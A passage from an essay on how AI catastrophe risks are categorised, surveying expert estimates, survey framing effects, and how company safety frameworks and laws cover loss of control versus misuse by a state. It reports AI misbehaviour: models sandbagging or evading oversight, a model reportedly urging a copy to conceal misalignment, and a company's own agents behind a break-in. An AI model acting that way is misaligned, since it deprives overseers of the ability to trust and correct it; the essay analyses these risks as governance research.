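| 18% (Saeri and colleagues) | Catastrophic harm from concentrated power or unfairly shared benefits | 2030 | No new mitigations |
| About 23% (nonplus) | Fewer than 25 people control the future | No date for the takeover | Superintelligence this century and solved alignment |
| About 50% (Christiano) | AI takeover | No date | People build AI as fast and as easily as they can |
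| 1 in 3 (Christiano, as Patel reports) | AI able to overthrow the government exists | Within a year | Nobody slows down |
| About 3% (forecasting tournament) | Human extinction from AI | This century | None |

Individual experts also differ widely when they answer the same question. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* describes a December 2024 survey on the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment. The median estimate was 10%, with a quarter of respondents at 1% or less and another quarter at 25% or more. In an earlier chart he discusses, experts' estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 range from 0.1% to 100%. He concludes that experts disagree too much for outsiders to defer to them.

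Some of that spread may come from assumptions the question left open. One of Hanania's readers suggested that the optimists are confident partly because they expect governments to ban or restrict the technology. Another said that much of the probability of survival comes from futures in which AI never becomes superhuman. An optimist with either expectation could agree with Christiano about what would happen if people built superintelligence as fast as they could, and still give a low overall estimate of the risk.

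### What a list leaves out

The set of categories can also change the answer. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested this with fault trees, the engineering method that Critch and Russell borrowed. They showed people a tree of reasons why a car might not start, including a weak battery, a defective ignition system and vandalism, with a last branch for "all other problems". People estimated the share of failures each branch caused.

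Those who saw the full tree gave about 8% to the last branch, "all other problems". Another group saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism. The first group had given these three a combined 39%, so the second group should have given "all other problems" about 47%, but they gave it only 14%. They had mostly overlooked the missing causes and assigned the difference to the remaining branches. Experienced mechanics made the same kind of error.

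Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a more general explanation in 1994, which they called support theory. People judge descriptions of events, and each description brings some amount of supporting evidence to mind. If s(A) is the support for A and s(B) the support for its alternative, then the judged probability of A is

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Splitting a description into parts tends to increase its support, because each part reminds people of something they had overlooked. Support theory holds that the support for a description is no greater than the combined support for its parts. In one experiment, students put the chance that a death in the United States was due to natural causes at 58%. Other students, who judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, gave them 22%, 18% and 33%, which add up to 73%.

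Surveys of AI researchers show a similar pattern. In 2022 and 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. In both surveys, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that future AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Other respondents, chosen at random, gave a median of 10% when asked about the same outcome resulting from humans being unable to control advanced AI.

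The second outcome is part of the first, so it can't be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody had to contradict themselves to produce this result. The doubling may also overstate the difference, since medians jump easily between 5% and 10% when most people answer in round numbers. But support theory predicts a difference in this direction, because "future AI advances" leaves respondents to imagine how the disaster happens, while "inability to control" supplies a mechanism.

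If this applies to state misuse, the probability that people give it depends on how many entries a list gives it. People who see a single entry for misuse may think of terrorists and hackers and forget about governments. If they see separate entries for purchase, compulsion, theft and an alliance with a company's leaders, they will consider four ways a government could do it, and their four estimates would probably add up to more. The Delphi panel judged 24 risks separately, and nonplus divides human takeover into routes, so both could have produced higher totals than a single question would. This prediction is based on experiments on cars and causes of death, and AI experts may be less susceptible to the effect, though the mechanics were susceptible despite their expertise.

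A longer list can be more accurate, as it would have been for the people who forgot about ignition systems. The experiments show that the total depends on the list, but not which list would give the right total for an event that has never happened.

A list also can't include harms that nobody has thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) divide possible catastrophes into those that have occurred, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has imagined yet. A standard insurance model adds up the losses from each event, so an insurer has to estimate how often events happen and how much each one costs. The insurer can't estimate either for an event that nobody has imagined. With most medicines, by contrast, doctors know what liver damage looks like and only have to find out how often a drug causes it.

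Carpenter and colleagues propose that one team write detailed catastrophe scenarios and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate their probabilities and costs. The teams would repeat this regularly to widen the range of events they have imagined. As a precedent, the US terrorism insurance programme gave insurers a scenario in which a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta on a particular Tuesday morning. The insurers had to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers.

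Keeping the teams apart matters because people who have written a vivid story may come to believe it. Carpenter and colleagues expect the process to restrain excessive pessimism as well as complacency, since underwriters can give an implausible story a low probability. The method suits a cyberattack or a dirty bomb better than misuse by the head of government. An underwriter can price a damaged port, but would find it much harder to price millions of people losing the ability to vote out their government.

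### Is a mixture the likeliest disaster?

In 2021 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett published a survey on which kind of AI catastrophe was most likely. They sent it to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Respondents had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, then divide the probability among several scenarios, including superintelligence, war and misuse. The researchers disagreed considerably about which scenario was most likely, and most were very uncertain about their own answers.

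Barak's guess in July 2026 was also about which disaster would be most likely if one happened. He thinks the years to 2030 and beyond will probably go well. If they went badly, he would expect a "hot mess" of several causes combining more than a single failure. In a fault tree, this would be close to the last branch, which covers all other problems. Barak gives that branch the most weight, while people in the 1978 experiments gave it too little.

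His guess is hard to compare with the surveys because he gave no probability and the categories overlap. His example of a hot mess includes job losses, a terrorist attack, restrictions on the best models and an arms race with China. If a survey allowed only one cause per disaster, respondents would classify this example as misuse, war or competition, depending on which event they thought was decisive. Mixed cases also make it hard to estimate the probabilities of human and AI takeover separately.

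Barak also declined to commit to a date, saying the "2030" in his title could just as well be 2035 or 2040. A LessWrong reader objected that a prediction with a firm date can turn out to be false, which helps people judge how much attention to pay to the forecaster next time. Barak replied that he doesn't claim to be a superforecaster, someone with an exceptional record of accurate predictions.

Barak considers the story in *AI 2027* unlikely, but another reader, who admitted to being biased, answered that it "seems to be basically what's actually going to happen". If so, misaligned AI would be much more likely than a hot mess. But an arms race and political panic also drive events in *AI 2027*, so the two could agree on much of the story and still label it differently.

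Barak has since sounded less confident that people will stay in control. According to Zvi, in *Being Against Handoverism*, Barak thinks people will quickly lose control of AI on the current path. To avoid this, they would have to use AI to monitor other AI and keep the trustworthy systems ahead of the rest, which would require limiting the rate of progress. Barak doesn't know a good way to set that limit. This makes loss of control a larger part of what he fears, but it is consistent with his earlier guess, since a mixed failure can include loss of control.

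### Where the disagreement lies

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, give reasons to expect that better questions would bring people's estimates only somewhat closer together. They analysed what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI risks between April 2018 and March 2026.

They had AI models break each argument into its premises, sort these into facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values, and fill in premises that speakers had left unstated. They then compared every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, and looked for the point where the two arguments first diverged. If each type of premise had caused disagreement in proportion to how often people used it, facts would have been the most common source.

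| Type of premise | Expected share of root disagreements | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

About two thirds of the disagreements were over how AI works or what it will do. For example, LeCun and Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable, but LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and thinks good AI systems could help contain a bad one. Yampolskiy expects systems that modify themselves, and thinks an existential mistake leaves no second chance.

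The remaining 4% or so were over definitions, a surprisingly small share given how much the terms differ between lists of AI risks. But the method would miss much of this problem, because the models sorted conclusions by topic before comparing them. A speaker worried about dictators and another worried about rogue AI could both count as pessimists about existential risk, and Koçak and colleagues compared pessimists only with optimists. Their sample was also made up of podcast guests, who aren't representative of researchers. Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but they didn't check the later comparisons.

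Barak's exchange with the reader who defended *AI 2027* fits the pattern. Neither disputed that current models sometimes lie or cheat. The reader argued that a model would end up working against people, even without a secret plan at the start, if its goals differed slightly from theirs, working against them helped it reach those goals, and no trained-in rule, such as honesty, stopped it. In the reader's view, today's agents seldom get the opportunity to work against people because their tasks are short, but more powerful agents that ran for months with the responsibilities of a whole company would get it often.

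Barak replied that the important question is whether models can monitor each other. Developers regularly have one copy of a model watch another. He thinks this works because, as he had argued in his essay, the copies share no secret agenda. If they did, adding more monitors would not help.

Barak named two developments that would undermine his argument. The first is evidence that models have lasting goals that stay the same whether they are doing a task or monitoring one. The second is developers deploying AI as a single system that everyone talks to and that sees everything, instead of as many separate agents with limited information. Developers can choose whether to do this, so his forecast depends partly on what they decide.

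Evidence of the first kind may be hard to agree on. A third participant pointed to reported incidents in which a model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal signs of misalignment. Barak answered that the detection of these attempts showed that monitoring works. Attempts that monitors missed would be evidence against his view, but they would not appear in the reports.

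## How do the categories steer safeguards, laws and research?

Developers decide what to look for in a model largely by category of risk, and this partly determines whether anyone catches the model misbehaving. If a safety framework lists a danger as its own category, the developer tests for it, builds safeguards against it and makes specific people responsible for it. Otherwise, protection depends on contracts, on how the company trained the model, or on an employee happening to notice something wrong.

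### Which dangers have a heading

OpenAI tracks three areas in version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. A second group, the research categories, covers abilities that OpenAI understands less well, such as a model copying itself, getting around safety mechanisms, or "sandbagging" (hiding its real ability during tests). OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* has sections on harmful manipulation and loss of control.

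The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. The first covers models that help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, and the second covers models that could stand in for the world's few leading specialists in making new kinds. The third covers misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, where sabotage could make a later catastrophe much more likely. The fourth covers automated research.

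Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has headings for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and a combined group for machine-learning research and misalignment. The combined group includes a level for "stealth and situational awareness". A model reaches this level when it understands its circumstances and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control.

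| Document | Weapons | Cyberattack | Loss of control | Power concentration | Misuse by a state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, biological and chemical | Yes | Yes, in the *Frontier Governance Framework* | No | No heading of its own |
| Anthropic | Yes, chemical and biological | No threshold | Yes, as misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | No threshold | Only in recommendations for the whole industry |
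| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes, as stealth and situational awareness | No; harmful manipulation comes closest | No heading of its own |
| California's law | Yes | Yes, if the model acts without meaningful human oversight | Yes | No | No; lawful federal activity is exempt |

A government's use of AI could still fall under several of these headings. If officials used a model to develop a nerve agent, most of the documents would treat that as a weapons risk, whoever gave the order. But the head of government in the running example only reads messages, directs police and stays in office, and none of the four documents has a heading that covers this.

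Anthropic's policy comes closest to addressing state misuse of developers, at the threshold for automated research. It recommends that a developer whose models reach this level show that no users, "including those backed by top-tier states", become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using its products or stealing its weights. The developer should also be able to stop its own staff, including the chief executive, from getting around its internal rules. These recommendations would help against a state that uses the developer's products, steals its weights or works with its leaders. They contain much less about a state that compels or owns the company. They are also meant for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following them alone.

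In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold to the policy for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme develop weapons. The current version refers instead to a "well-resourced team", for example one with millions of dollars and several recent PhDs. The old threshold was about weapons, so it would not have covered a government that used a model against its own citizens.

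### How company lists become law

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, company frameworks served as a foundation for California's law, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. These laws now influence company frameworks too. OpenAI (2026) wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices fit the California law and the EU code of practice. A danger that companies left out of their early policies was less likely to enter the laws, and a company that writes a framework to satisfy those laws has little reason to add it.

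The law does cover loss of control. Stix and colleagues note that the EU code requires developers to assess and mitigate it, and that California includes it among the "critical safety incidents" that developers should identify, respond to and report.

A badly worded definition of loss of control could make state misuse easier. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would have the US Department of Energy evaluate the likelihood of loss-of-control scenarios. The definition that Stix and colleagues quote includes an AI system that behaves contrary to the instructions of its human designers or operators. A model that refused to sort opposition leaders' messages would arguably fit that definition. Officials could then present the refusal as a safety failure, much as the Pentagon cited Claude's refusals as a reason not to depend on Anthropic.

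### How a heading becomes work

Risk categories can determine which safeguards a model needs. For cybersecurity, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets a "Critical" threshold for models that, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI first judged that its Astra model might reach this threshold, then ran more evaluations. On 1 September 2026, it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach it, which meant that the model needed stronger safeguards.

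Safeguards can add considerable computing overhead. In August, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. Few companies would accept that much overhead to guard against a danger that nobody had defined.

Google DeepMind sets out the steps from a heading to a decision most fully:

1. Analysts work out the main ways a model could cause severe harm, and define the smallest set of capabilities it would need. This becomes the threshold.
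2. Staff run "early warning" tests to see how close a model is. They set an alert level slightly below the threshold, in case a model crosses it before the next full assessment.
3. If a model reaches the alert level, the company draws up a response plan, which usually includes better security for the weights and safeguards for users.
4. If the model reaches the threshold itself, staff write a safety case, an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.
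5. An internal body reviews the case before release, and staff update it if incidents show that it was wrong.

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer approve it, and at least 200 employees see the full text. If a model crosses the automated research threshold and the public version leaves out important information, Anthropic must get an outside review.

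OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before it moves from internal use to release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that a Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions and a board committee may oversee them. OpenAI also restructured its research systems after the Hugging Face break-in. It now believes it should train its most capable models without live internet access, and it has teams of its strongest models try to break out of their isolation.

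METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found provisions on accountability in 12 company policies, but conditions for halting development plans in only eight.

### Why capability tests miss state misuse

State misuse would be difficult to include at the first step of OpenAI's framework. The Decoder reports that a capability counts only if its danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. A government that used AI to end elections could meet the other four conditions, but the harm would be harder to measure because it depends on who controls the model and whether courts and voters can still stop them.

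Anthropic has kept its threshold for automated research despite that difficulty, though it admits that the threshold has "proven difficult to operationalize". A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. AI can also cross it by doubling the pace of AI progress, so that two years of progress fit into one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, for a combined growth of 9 times (3 × 3). At double the pace, the combined growth would be 81 times (9 × 9). Anthropic revised the definition in April 2026 and again in July.

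A more basic problem is that most tests measure the wrong kind of help. They test for uplift, or how much more harm someone could do with the model than without it. Google DeepMind's weapons threshold applies to "low to medium resourced actors" because they would gain most from the expertise a model can supply. A head of government already has experts, police and databases but may not have enough people willing to use them against the opposition. A model could do that work instead, and a test for dangerous knowledge would miss this kind of help completely.

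The skills needed to run a surveillance programme are also ordinary. A model has to read messages, match names across databases and write clear summaries, as it would for a hospital or an insurance company. Every useful model would cross a threshold for these skills, so a developer could not respond by holding such models back. Like any test before release, a test for these skills would also not account for safeguards that a government later orders the developer to remove.

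### What a test could measure

A better test would start by measuring how many people a model makes unnecessary. Evaluators could set up a fictional surveillance office and have officials run it with and without the model. If tracking 10,000 people takes 1,000 officials without AI and 20 with it, the model has cut the number of people who might refuse or leak by 98%. An ordinary safety test would not flag anything the model did.

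Evaluators could also check whether monitoring catches a pattern that no single task reveals. For example, a tax agency might hold 10,000 files, of which 500, or 5%, belong to donors to the opposition. Officials pick 200 people for audit, and 120 of them are donors, where a random choice would have included about 10. A monitor that checks one file at a time would detect nothing unusual. A monitor with access to all 200 files could detect that donors make up 60% of the audits, but only if it also had a list of donors. Developers could use the test to learn how many records a monitor needs to flag the pattern, and then decide which records to keep.

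Developers could also measure how long safeguards last in two ways. Engineers could test how much computing time and data it takes to retrain a model until it stops refusing. The developer could also run a drill with a fake government order, and record how many people have to approve it and whether anyone outside the executive branch and the developer's leadership finds out. A drill tests the developer more than the model, so it wouldn't fit easily into a framework that defines thresholds by capability.

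Publishing scores from these tests of how well a model replaces reluctant officials would help a government that wanted to replace them. The scores would be a poor basis for blocking a release, since a high score mostly means that the model is good at office work. They would be more useful for setting conditions on sales to governments, such as complete records and a monitor that the customer doesn't control.

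### Secrecy and exemptions

California's law explicitly exempts lawful federal activity. Company frameworks have no such exemption for military customers, but several of their provisions could have a similar effect.

Anthropic may remove material from its public risk reports to comply with national security restrictions or contracts. Outside reviewers see more than the public does, but Anthropic can still withhold whatever the law forbids it to share. If a government misused Claude on a classified network, Anthropic might be legally barred from showing those reviewers the evidence. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer checks major contracts against the Responsible Scaling Policy, but a surveillance contract could pass because the policy has no threshold for surveillance.

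Google DeepMind may skip a full capability assessment for a low-risk external deployment if its reviewers accept the remaining risk. It describes such deployments as small, private releases to particular groups or organisations. Skipping the assessment makes sense for trusted testers, who are few and unlikely to build a weapon. But a classified deployment for one police agency could fit the same description, even though its few users could affect many citizens.

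Under the framework, Google DeepMind also aims to tell the appropriate government authorities if a model poses a serious danger to public safety that the company hasn't contained. This is plainly right for a bioweapon or an escaping model, but in a case of state misuse, the warning could go to the people causing the danger. A safer rule would add a court, a legislature or a foreign safety institute to the recipients, though each would raise its own problems with classified information.

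### Rules outside the frameworks

Companies handle much of this danger outside their main safety frameworks. Anthropic says its scaling policy covers only the catastrophic risks it gives the highest priority, and that its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society deal with other concerns. The two limits it refused to drop for the Pentagon were terms of use, so it fought its largest dispute over government power without relying on the scaling policy.

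The rules that come closest to addressing state misuse are in the section of Claude's constitution on concentrations of power. Under its scaling policy, Anthropic plans to log all critical development work once models can automate research. AI would search the logs for suspicious behaviour by staff or other AI systems, and for training that departs from the constitution. The search could expose an executive who was secretly making the model loyal to himself. If a government openly ordered such retraining, the logs would record it, but Anthropic's staff would already know.

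### Oversight or character?

Barak calls the constitution's section thoughtful but would rely on oversight. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, he argues that if a country needs its AI to be heroic to prevent a dictatorship, it has already lost. He points out that great political heroes were all controversial, and he wants AI to have the good character of a neighbour who helps carry the groceries.

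He thinks the traits that make AI a poor political actor could make it a good inspector. It follows rules predictably, and officials can't hide evidence from it among thousands of documents. He also thinks the democratic process, not AI companies, should determine how governments use AI and who checks them.

Such oversight needs records, which can conflict with privacy. Some customers want the developer to keep none of their data, and Barak thinks this could become a problem once models can help create powerful weapons. He proposes letting only AI monitors read the data, with clear rules on what they may report and strict limits on how long anyone keeps it. The same arrangement could reveal misuse by a government, provided that government doesn't control the monitor.

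That condition is also the weak point of his argument. Oversight takes time and depends on courts, legislatures and a free press, and a head of government who ignores an election may already be attacking them. A model's refusal takes effect as soon as an official gives the order. The government may eventually remove the refusal, but first it has to find engineers, explain what it wants and wait for a new model. Each step creates witnesses and records that overseers can use. The public knows as much as it does about the Pentagon's demands because Anthropic refused them and the dispute went to court.

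Oversight also depends partly on the AI's character. An AI inspector that would hide evidence if a senior official told it to would be useless, so someone has to train it not to. Barak is right that a model can't refuse an abuse it can't recognise, as with the tax audits. Only oversight could work in those cases. Against an open order to spy on the opposition, a country would be better off with both oversight and a model that refuses.

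### How many people work on the problem

80,000 Hours knows of "a few dozen people at a handful of organisations" who work on the danger of AI-enabled power concentration, and even fewer who do so full time. It contrasts them with the many people in governments, universities and civil society who study power concentration in general. 80,000 Hours knows the field well, but its figure isn't a census and would leave out, for example, a lawyer who works on surveillance but never uses the term "power concentration". The figure is therefore a better measure of how many people work under this heading than of how many work on the danger.

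The number is also small partly because of the advice people get. Although 80,000 Hours ranks the problem among the most pressing in the world, it recommends that most people keep the risk in mind for now and not work on it directly. Badly executed plans could backfire, and nobody yet knows which measures work, because so few people have tried any. 80,000 Hours is more hopeful about technical measures such as alignment audits and internal security, but warns that people in authority could remove them when they become inconvenient.

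The sociologist Michael Mann divided power into ideological, economic, military and political kinds, which helps to show where the work might go. Governments probably have more to do than engineers on economic power, because the main questions concern wages, taxes and ownership. Engineers have more to offer on military and political power. They could design weapons that several people must authorise, models that put the law before their operator's instructions, or audits that reveal when someone has taken over a system. Political scientists have studied how rulers guard against coups, and some of the same methods might help institutions resist a ruler.

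A danger can appear in a list of AI risks without leading to any safeguards, laws or research. One complaint about *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) is that its remedies restrain individuals and companies but not governments. Some might even strengthen governments. If developers had to prove that a model was nearly harmless before releasing its weights, few could release any. People would then depend on a handful of large companies, which a government can supervise far more easily than thousands of users with their own copies.

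It is harder to tell whether attention to one danger takes attention from another. Measuring this would require tracking grants and job moves over several years, or running an experiment in which only some participants read about one danger before all of them divide a budget among several. Counting the people who work on each danger isn't enough, because those who study misaligned AI might otherwise have worked on something unrelated to AI. Impressions from inside the field, such as the grant-maker's doubt about whether the AI safety community had been right to focus on misalignment, can't settle the question either.

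The companies' own documents offer modest evidence that the categories steer safeguards. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's scaling policy took effect on 24 February 2026, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum. Anthropic revised the policy four times over the next five months, and the published list of changes covers automated research, weapons, outside reviewers and redactions. None of the listed changes concerns misuse by a government. After the Hugging Face break-in, however, OpenAI was rewriting its framework within about a month of discovering that its own agents were responsible. The break-in fitted existing categories and came as Astra approached an existing threshold, so OpenAI could apply what it had learned to the framework it already had. Anthropic responded to the Pentagon in court and through its contract terms, so the lack of a policy change on government misuse doesn't mean that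 the company ignored the danger.
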